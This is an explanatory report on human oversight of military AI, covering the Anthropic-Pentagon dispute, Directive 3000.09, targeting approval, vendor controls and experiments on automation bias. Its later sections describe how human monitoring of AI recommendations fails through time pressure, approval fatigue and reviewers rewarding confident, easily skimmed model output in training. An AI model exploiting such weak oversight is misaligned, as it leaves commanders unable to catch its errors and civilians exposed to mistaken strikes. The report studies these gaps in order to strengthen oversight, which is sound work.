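# Human oversight of military AI before, during and after use, and whether vendors can stop a use they forbid

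## Background: how AI enters military decisions and where someone can stop it

Military AI ranges from software for ordering spare parts to missiles that choose their own targets. General-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed largely for civilian customers, are a recent addition. Armed forces now use them to analyze intelligence, plan operations and help choose targets. Human oversight means that a person has both the authority and the practical means to prevent, stop or correct what a system does. That person can act before the system goes into use, while it runs, or after its output has had an effect. The vendor, the company that develops and supplies the model, may try to restrict how the customer uses it at the same three stages.

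The best-documented case is American. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon is called the "Department of Defense" in a 1949 statute and the "Department of War" in a September 2025 executive order, and both sides in the later litigation used the newer name.

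In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that allows it to exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under one statute in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under another in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

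### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Claude and its competitors are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and produce text in answer to a request, or prompt. Headquarters staff might ask one to condense two hundred patrol reports into a page, or to draft several ways of moving a brigade across a river. Anthropic says US national security agencies use Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

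Most of this is decision support, meaning systems that rank, summarise or recommend and leave the act to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A drone that circles over an area and dives onto any radar it detects is an autonomous weapon, even with no language model on board. Even a highly capable model is still decision support if its output is a list for an officer to read.

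The border between decision support and autonomous weapon systems is less firm than the definitions suggest, because the same model can be used in both. A model that produces a target list is decision support if the list goes to a screen, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon system if the list goes to a launcher and no one has to approve it. The California court noted that Claude can carry out tasks without continuing direction from its user once it has access to software tools, and that the risk of mistaken output grows when it works that way.

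AI that only supports decisions can still contribute to killing. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that armed forces already use AI for decision support and to generate targets, including in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and argues that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with the resulting harm to civilians. The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools in the Iran conflict and maintains that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the tools were not fully autonomous weapons, but the statement does not establish how much the people making those decisions knew or how long they had to decide.

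### Where a language model fits in the targeting cycle

US doctrine for targets that appear at short notice divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, the force decides whether to strike and with what.

| Step | What the force does | What a language model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches intelligence for signs of a possible target | Reads and translates reports and intercepted messages, picks out passages that deserve a closer look |
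| Fix | Establishes what the object is and exactly where it is | Compares descriptions across reports and points out contradictions; the position itself comes from sensors |
| Track | Keeps the object under observation | Summarises updates; radar and image-recognition software do most of the work |
| Target | Weighs the strike, including its legality and the likely civilian harm, chooses a weapon and obtains authority | Ranks candidates, drafts options, retrieves the rules and protected sites that apply |
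| Engage | Carries out the strike | Nothing, in a decision-support role; with access to tools it could pass an order to a weapon |
| Assess | Judges the effect and whether to strike again | Compares reports from before and after, drafts the damage assessment |

Armed forces publish little about which software did what in a particular strike, so the last column describes capability rather than confirmed practice. Language models are likely to matter most in finding, targeting and assessing, which mostly involve working with documents, while fixing and tracking depend on sensors.

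Errors can also carry over from one step of the cycle to later ones. If a model misreads a report at the first step, the misreading can appear at the fourth as an established fact with a rank beside it. If the same model later drafts the damage assessment from the same reports, it may well repeat the mistake, so the force's check on the strike is not really independent of the reasoning that led to it.

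### Forty targets and four kinds of oversight

Suppose a commander's staff feeds a model three days of intelligence reports, and the model returns 40 possible targets, ranked by military value, with a line of reasons for each. Number 12 is listed as a barracks, but the report behind that label is two years old, and the building is now a clinic. Who could catch the error?

Prior approval is permission that someone gives before a system, a kind of use, a mission or a single strike goes ahead. If a headquarters had tested the ranking tool and approved it for vehicles but not for buildings, number 12 would never have reached the list. Approval based on average accuracy would have helped less. A tool that labels 95 per cent of objects correctly may pass its test comfortably and still put about two wrong entries into a list of 40, and the people who approve it cannot know in advance which two.

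With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that particular act, so number 12 is not struck unless the commander agrees to it. Only this arrangement requires a person to consider the clinic itself before the strike, but its value depends on what she can check. An hour for the whole list gives her 90 seconds per entry, which is enough to read the model's reasons but probably not to find out how old the underlying report is. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. And she sees only what the model includes, so her review will not cover a better target it left off the list or a warning it dropped from a summary.

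With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Here the software would assign the 40 entries to weapons in order, and an officer could abort any strike within, say, thirty seconds. If the officer failed to act, the clinic would be destroyed, whereas with a human in the loop it would not be struck unless the commander approved. This would count as an autonomous weapon system despite the supervisor, because each strike goes ahead without further human action.

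In after-the-fact review, investigators examine a decision and its effects once someone has carried it out. They could trace number 12 back to the old report, and the force could compensate the victims, discipline an officer or withdraw the tool. Review comes too late to protect the clinic, but reviewers can compare many strikes and may notice that most of the wrong entries rest on reports more than a year old, which a commander with 90 seconds per entry would be unlikely to spot. They can do this only if the force has kept the list, the sources and the version of the model.

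These categories overlap somewhat in practice. A commander who goes through the list the evening before and approves strikes one by one is giving prior approval, but she sees much the same information as a human in the loop, except for the news that comes in overnight.

### The vendor's options at the same points

Before use, a vendor can write limits into its contract, usually through a usage policy, which lists the uses customers agree to avoid. The policy might forbid ranking human targets altogether. During use, the model can refuse a request, or a classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or outputs, can block the answer. Afterwards, the vendor can terminate the service.

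The commander can reject number 12 and approve number 13, but the vendor's controls are less selective. A usage policy and a classifier work on kinds of use, and termination affects every use, including those the vendor doesn't object to. Termination also tends to be slow. When the Pentagon itself decided to abandon Claude, it allowed up to six months for the change, and in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move of classified systems was about 90 per cent complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

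To veto a particular use in the strict sense, by preventing or halting it, a vendor would have to know of that use in time. Whether Anthropic ever sought such a power is disputed. Michael stated in the litigation that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a prohibition. On that account, the contract limit would have become something like a human in the loop, with the human at the vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the operational chain of decision beyond its usage policy. Michael's account and the court's finding could both be true, since Anthropic could see an offer to consider exceptions as a concession while the Pentagon saw it as a demand for approval rights.

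### Who stands between vendor and soldier

A soldier who asks Claude a question often does not deal directly with Anthropic. The vendor supplies the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on servers that the government has authorised for sensitive data. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds it into a larger program with databases, maps and user accounts. All of this may run on a classified network, which the military keeps separate from the public internet, so that prompts and answers do not flow back to the vendor.

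Military users can reach AI models by several routes. CDAO described one through Ask Sage, which powers an Army workspace open to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and others through the Pentagon's own data platforms, including Advana and the Palantir-supplied Maven Smart System. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. One official complained to Vincent that it did not let users build agents, set-ups in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. What a model can do for a soldier therefore depends a good deal on the software around it.

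The contract can also go through an intermediary. According to the California court, the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work, and a memorandum by Michael likewise refers to the company's terms with the Pentagon's prime contractor. A vendor in this position has an agreement with the intermediary, but the people who might break its rules work for another organization.

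Anthropic also sees very little of how the military uses its models. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the safeguard cannot interrupt anything. The court found that the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The model stays unchanged after delivery until a newly trained one replaces it, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before they approve it. These findings rest on evidence from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that it held no back door. But the government did not rebut them, and it gave up its earlier claim to the contrary.

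So any technical block in such a deployment has to be built into the model, or the software around it, before delivery. Other vendors may have different arrangements. Rosen mentions reports that OpenAI's agreement provides for cloud-only deployment and security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon, which might let the company see more of how its models are used, although the contract is not public.

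A vendor without such a view can learn about a use only by asking. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that an Anthropic employee asked a senior Palantir executive about their platform's role in the operation against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The court record appears to describe the same episode, without naming the operation. It does not show whether the concern was moral, legal or about whether Claude could do the job, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memorandum nevertheless listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

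## Approval before use: what is reviewed, by whom and under which rules

In the example of the 40 targets, prior approval could come at four levels. The Pentagon could approve the ranking tool for service, a headquarters could limit its use to vehicles, a commander could approve one night's operation in which the tool has a stated role, and someone could approve the strike on target 12.

A narrower approval can draw on more facts. The people who approve the tool see its test results but know nothing about the clinic, whereas the officer who approves the strike can ask for a photograph from that morning. But narrow approvals take more time because someone has to repeat them. One approval of the tool covers every list it will produce, while approving 40 strikes at ten minutes each takes almost seven hours, and there is another list the next day. Armed forces therefore combine the levels and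 rely on the broader ones when they expect to be short of time. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot approve each interception, so the important decision is whether to switch on the automatic defences beforehand.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on approving systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It is internal policy rather than a statute, so the executive branch can change it without Congress.

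The directive's central requirement is that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions be designed to leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that its only radars are military, and launches a radar-hunting drone for one hour. She has arguably exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody approved the particular radar that the drone destroys. But the directive also requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request input from the operator.

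The level of review depends on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior approvals:

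1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. The reviewers now look for demonstrated results, including realistic tests, trained operators, a usable off switch, a way to monitor changes in the weapon's use or surroundings, and a final legal review.

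Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second and third are weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, and weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both must have an operator who can intervene, and both may select only materiel targets, such as missiles or drones. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

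The testing duties apply to exempt weapons too. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must collect data and retest the weapon if it changes. The directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate, leaving the thresholds to officials.

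The directive does not require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But an autonomous weapon by definition needs no operator to approve its targets, and the senior reviews decide which such weapons may go ahead. Michael Horowitz, who directed the policy office responsible for the directive when the 2023 version came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

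The official may have been describing current practice, which outsiders can hardly check. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how often reviewers refuse a weapon or what they accept as an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the process seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

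### Decision-support systems mostly fall outside it

The directive applies only to weapon systems. If the ranking model sends its 40 targets to a screen at headquarters, the directive probably does not cover it. If engineers build the same model into a weapon, where it cues possible targets to the operator, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and the design and testing duties apply but the senior reviews do not. If the model sends its list straight to a launcher, the combination is an autonomous weapon system and needs both senior approvals unless an exemption applies. The model could make the same mistake about the clinic in all three arrangements.

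The first case is only probable because the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, and a lawyer could argue that targeting software is such equipment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to partly settle this by extending the definition to software that commands munitions. That would clearly cover the model connected to a launcher, but not the list on the screen, since an officer has to act before anyone fires. However, CSIS also suggests covering any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is far broader. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

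For decision support, the Pentagon relies more on softer guidance, notably a 2021 memorandum with six tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how well ten AI projects followed them, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarised the results. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials on four projects told the auditors that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. There is clearer evidence of understaffing, since the office that helps teach the guidelines had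 filled three of the ten posts it was authorised to fill.

### The update due in September 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by 10 November.

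In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as relying on a human to initiate actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", that is, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. These passages are in a chapter on the future of targeting, which does not itself authorise any such system. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

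Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened the approvals for counter-drone weapons. Under his memorandum of 28 September, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking their troops. Hegseth has since reissued the memorandum with corrections, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision and so are already exempt from the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, which leaves the legal and safety reviews among the main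 checks before their use.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 applies them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and to modifications of those weapons.

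Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For a machine-learning system, they rely on test data to answer the last question, but a weapon that distinguishes tanks from lorries in a desert may fail to do so in a town. Reviewers assess the weapon in its expected use and do not decide whether a particular strike is lawful.

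Each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. It is also unsettled whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Software that drafts target lists is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it is arguably a means or method of warfare if it influences whom the force attacks.

### Approval of a single strike

Approving a particular strike usually involves three things. Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom forces may use violence, and may require a higher headquarters to approve some targets. A collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to civilians and civilian objects nearby. Engagement authority is the power to order the strike, which a commander may hold or delegate.

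The US method for estimating collateral damage has up to five levels. Analysts first confirm the target and check for protected or civilian objects around it. If the risk is not clearly low, they then consider the target's size, the choice of weapon, and the direction and timing of the attack, and at the last level they estimate casualties. A higher estimate can mean that a more senior commander must make the decision.

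This procedure could save the clinic, but only if someone questions the label "barracks". Analysts who accept the label will calculate the danger to the neighbouring houses but treat the people inside as soldiers, so even a careful estimate can be wrong about the most important fact, which is who is in the building. A list of protected sites helps if it includes the building as a clinic. The staff may have days to check a planned strike but only minutes to check a target that appears at short notice, and the revised doctrine expects AI to shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing at it.

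### Nuclear launch as an absolute requirement

US policy does require a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review applied the requirement to all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end their use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress also declared, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

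Such a rule is easier to keep for nuclear weapons than for conventional strikes. Only the president can order their use, no president has done so since 1945, and almost any delay is better than a mistaken launch. The same rule would be a much greater burden on a force that carries out hundreds of strikes a day, and in missile defence the delay might result in the loss of a ship. Even for nuclear weapons, a human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision, because the president might have only minutes to judge a false warning. The 2022 wording is meant to address this by covering the steps that inform the decision as well as the order itself.

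The rule now has somewhat less written support. The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security prohibited removing the human from these nuclear steps. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it does provide for a classified annex.

### General-purpose models and updates

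System-level approval works best when the system has a fixed purpose. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Officials can list most of these for a missile-defence gun, but a general-purpose language model has no particular mission or set of targets. Staff may obtain it to summarise maintenance reports, and an officer can ask it to rank buildings for attack the same afternoon. A rule that requires a new review only when the software is modified would not cover this change in use, because the model is the same.

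Reviewers could approve a class of uses, but someone would then have to enforce its limits, and a prompt may not show whether a use falls within them. For example, a prompt asking which buildings in a district have the most traffic at night could help plan a relief convoy or an air raid. The approval would also have to cover the surrounding software, because giving a model access to a new database or the ability to send orders can matter more than changing the model.

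Updates cause the opposite difficulty, since the use stays the same while the model changes. A new version may do better on average but worse on one kind of document, such as handwritten reports in a particular dialect. A full review of every version would be slow, but skipping it would mean relying on the approval of an earlier version. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but it also requires testing and says that no company may materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The value of that approval depends on the tests, and a test set that omits the handwritten reports will not reveal that the new version handles them worse.

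Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software address such problems. They invented two programs, an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator and a conventional application that plans fuel-efficient flights. They then followed both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software, and looked for guidance on five concerns. They coded the guidance "Explicit" if it gave a program office direct instructions, "Partial" if it was relevant but too unspecific to apply consistently, and "Absent" if there was none. The targeting program received these codes:

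| Concern | Code | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum requirements for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the office also finds the supplementary guidance on AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Maintenance and updates | Partial | Fixed triggers for retraining or renewed authorisation |
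| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review gate |

Human oversight was rated "Partial" because the Pentagon has many principles on it, but the pathway has no fixed point at which anyone must verify that an operator can really supervise and override the system. A program could reach development without documented limits on use. Lugo and Davis also warn that an office may treat a material change of model as an ordinary software release. The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, whose users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. That comparison suggests that the gaps are related to AI and are not just a general weakness of the pathway.

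The study covers only documents, so it does not show how real programs behave. One of its two authors, who has worked in defence acquisition, did all the coding, so the study did not measure whether a second reader would agree. A capable program office could also fill the gaps on its own initiative. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier, and the Pentagon has since issued a new software instruction, in force from 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction requires teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test software. That may help with traceability, but it concerns AI as a programmer's tool and does not obviously supply the missing gate for human oversight.

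### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could set limits that no single defence ministry can waive. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The drafts would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and require human judgment and control for the others.

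The group works by consensus, so a single government can block the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that states still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and has shown more support for new rules. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to adopt a resolution calling for further consultations in New York. Such resolutions are not binding, and in November 2025 the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against a follow-up in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

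As of 10 November 2026, the review conference was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It could open negotiations on a treaty, extend the experts' work or fail to agree. Supporters of a ban could then negotiate outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though probably without the largest military powers. The experts' drafts concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on them would not cover a model that only gives an officer a list.

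## Human decisions while the system is running: how they work and how often they catch errors

The people who approve a tool before use cannot know which of its recommendations will be wrong, so its users have to find those errors. How many they catch depends largely on how much time they have and whether they can check the tool's output against other information.

### The approval step

In the example of the 40 targets, the officer reviewing number 12 probably sees on her screen a point on a map, the label "barracks", a few lines of reasons and perhaps a confidence score. She can approve the entry, reject it or send it back for more work. Real systems seem to work similarly. According to ABC 17 News, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a video how the Maven Smart System identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to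 consider. He said the same work used to involve eight or nine separate systems.

Merging those systems saves time, but it might also obscure where information comes from. More than 150 data sources feed Maven, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). An analyst who had to open three systems at least knew she was using three. On a merged display, three entries that call a building a barracks may all come from the same two-year-old report. Unless the display shows the origin and date of each entry, the officer could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

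A check is independent only if it could come out differently when the model is wrong. Asking the model to explain number 12 again fails this test, because the new explanation would rest on the same report. Opening the report is better, since the officer would see its date. A fresh drone image would be better still, but it could take from a few minutes to several hours. She also has to suspect an error before she spends that time, and she has little reason to when 38 of the 40 entries on the list are correct.

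If she does not answer, nothing happens to the clinic, and the entry waits in the queue or expires. The system's designers have to set an expiry time for both recommendations and approvals, because a lorry that was carrying rockets may be carrying flour an hour later.

### Supervision and abort

With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. To save the clinic, she has thirty seconds to notice number 12, realise that something is wrong and get an abort order through to the weapon. If she is busy with another alarm or the radio link fails, the clinic is hit. If the system had needed her approval, the failed link would have prevented the strike.

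Requiring approval is still the wrong choice for a ship under missile attack, since firing an unnecessary interceptor usually does far less harm than letting a missile through. The case for approval is strongest when the target poses no immediate danger and the force has time to check it again.

The two arrangements can also become hard to tell apart. A system whose interface has one button that approves all 40 entries still formally has a human in the loop. A tired reviewer who approves entries out of habit lets through the same errors as a tired supervisor who does nothing.

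### How many recommendations a reviewer can handle

An example with invented numbers, including the catch rates, illustrates how pace limits what reviewers can do. Suppose a system produces 120 recommendations an hour and six of them (5 per cent) are wrong. Reviewers who spend three minutes on each recommendation catch 70 per cent of the errors, and reviewers who spend 20 seconds catch 20 per cent.

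| | Three minutes each | 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time per hour | 360 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reviewers needed | Six, fully occupied | One, occupied two-thirds of the time |
| Errors caught per hour | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Errors let through per hour | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The slower method lets through less than half as many errors but takes nine times as much work. Six reviewers is the bare minimum. They would be busy every minute, so they could not absorb a surge. If 30 recommendations arrive in ten minutes, the six reviewers will clear 20. New ones then keep arriving as fast as the reviewers can clear them, so a backlog of ten remains until arrivals slow or someone starts to hurry.

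A catch rate doesn't count the correct targets a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected all 120 recommendations would catch all six errors, but she would also reject 114 correct targets, some of which may be rocket launchers about to fire.

A better model may help more than extra reviewers. If the model were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, it would make 1.2 errors an hour, and even the hurried reviewer would let through only about one, compared with 1.8 for the careful team with the worse model. This assumes that the hurried reviewer's catch rate would stay the same as errors became rarer, but it may well fall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of research on automation, which found that people accepted significantly more wrong advice from systems that were constantly highly accurate than from systems whose accuracy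 varied. At one error per hundred recommendations, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each would go about half an hour, on average, between errors.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified both jets as incoming missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, including failures in the automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from foe, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

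Two accidents are not enough to calculate a catch rate, which also depends on how often Patriot crews corrected similar mistakes. But they illustrate why the right to intervene may be of little use in a short engagement. A crew that sees an aircraft mainly as a symbol on the radar screen has few ways to discover that the symbol is wrong.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Teaching operators to distrust their systems would therefore prevent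 some mistakes and cause others.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can count such errors in experiments because they know the right answers. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for a journal article published in 2024. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and part of the aircraft was always hidden.

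After each answer, most participants received advice that supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers decided at random whether it was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. But changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure reliance on advice, not how often it caused mistakes.

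In the experiment closest to military practice, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

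Those percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the algorithm in 8.3 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2 per cent. Because the study included only 236 cadets, their true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 12 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce roughly 520 rounds with AI advice, and the study analysed 516. The count therefore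 seems to include many rounds in which cadets already agreed with the algorithm and had no reason to switch. If so, the rates of following wrong advice are also somewhat too low, because bad advice cannot change a wrong answer that already matches it.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. However, people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

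Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. That would be sensible if the description indicated how accurate the advice was, but in the experiment it did not. This suggests that official approval could make officers more willing to accept a system's mistakes as well as its correct advice.

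It is hard to say whether officers at a real headquarters would do better or worse. They have more experience than cadets, and lives depend on their decisions. But participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a ranked list sees the machine's answer first. The survey also took cadets a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue or habit to develop. Ordinary tests of AI models do not settle the question either because, as Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out, they do not adequately assess how people work with AI under stress, time pressure and military hierarchy.

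### The effect of long use

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight can weaken the abilities it depends on. They discuss AI agents that ask a person to approve some of their steps. The overseer has to follow a rapid stream of plans and results while requests for approval keep coming. She may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what she approves.

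Over time, she also gets less practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The machine handles the routine cases, so the person is out of practice when an unusual one needs her judgment. An analyst who has not located a barracks from raw intelligence for a year may have trouble seeing why a model's reasoning about number 12 is wrong.

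Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect later versions of the model. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This seems less likely with Claude on classified networks, since the California court found that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. It could still happen if the Pentagon or an integrator used its own approval records to adjust a system.

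The paper's argument rests on existing research, much of it on civilian work such as programming, and it contains no new experiment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, that operators review outputs less critically as agents prove useful. It is based partly on interviews with 14 experts. Their views are worth considering, but interviews cannot measure how far the share of errors a targeting officer catches falls after six months.

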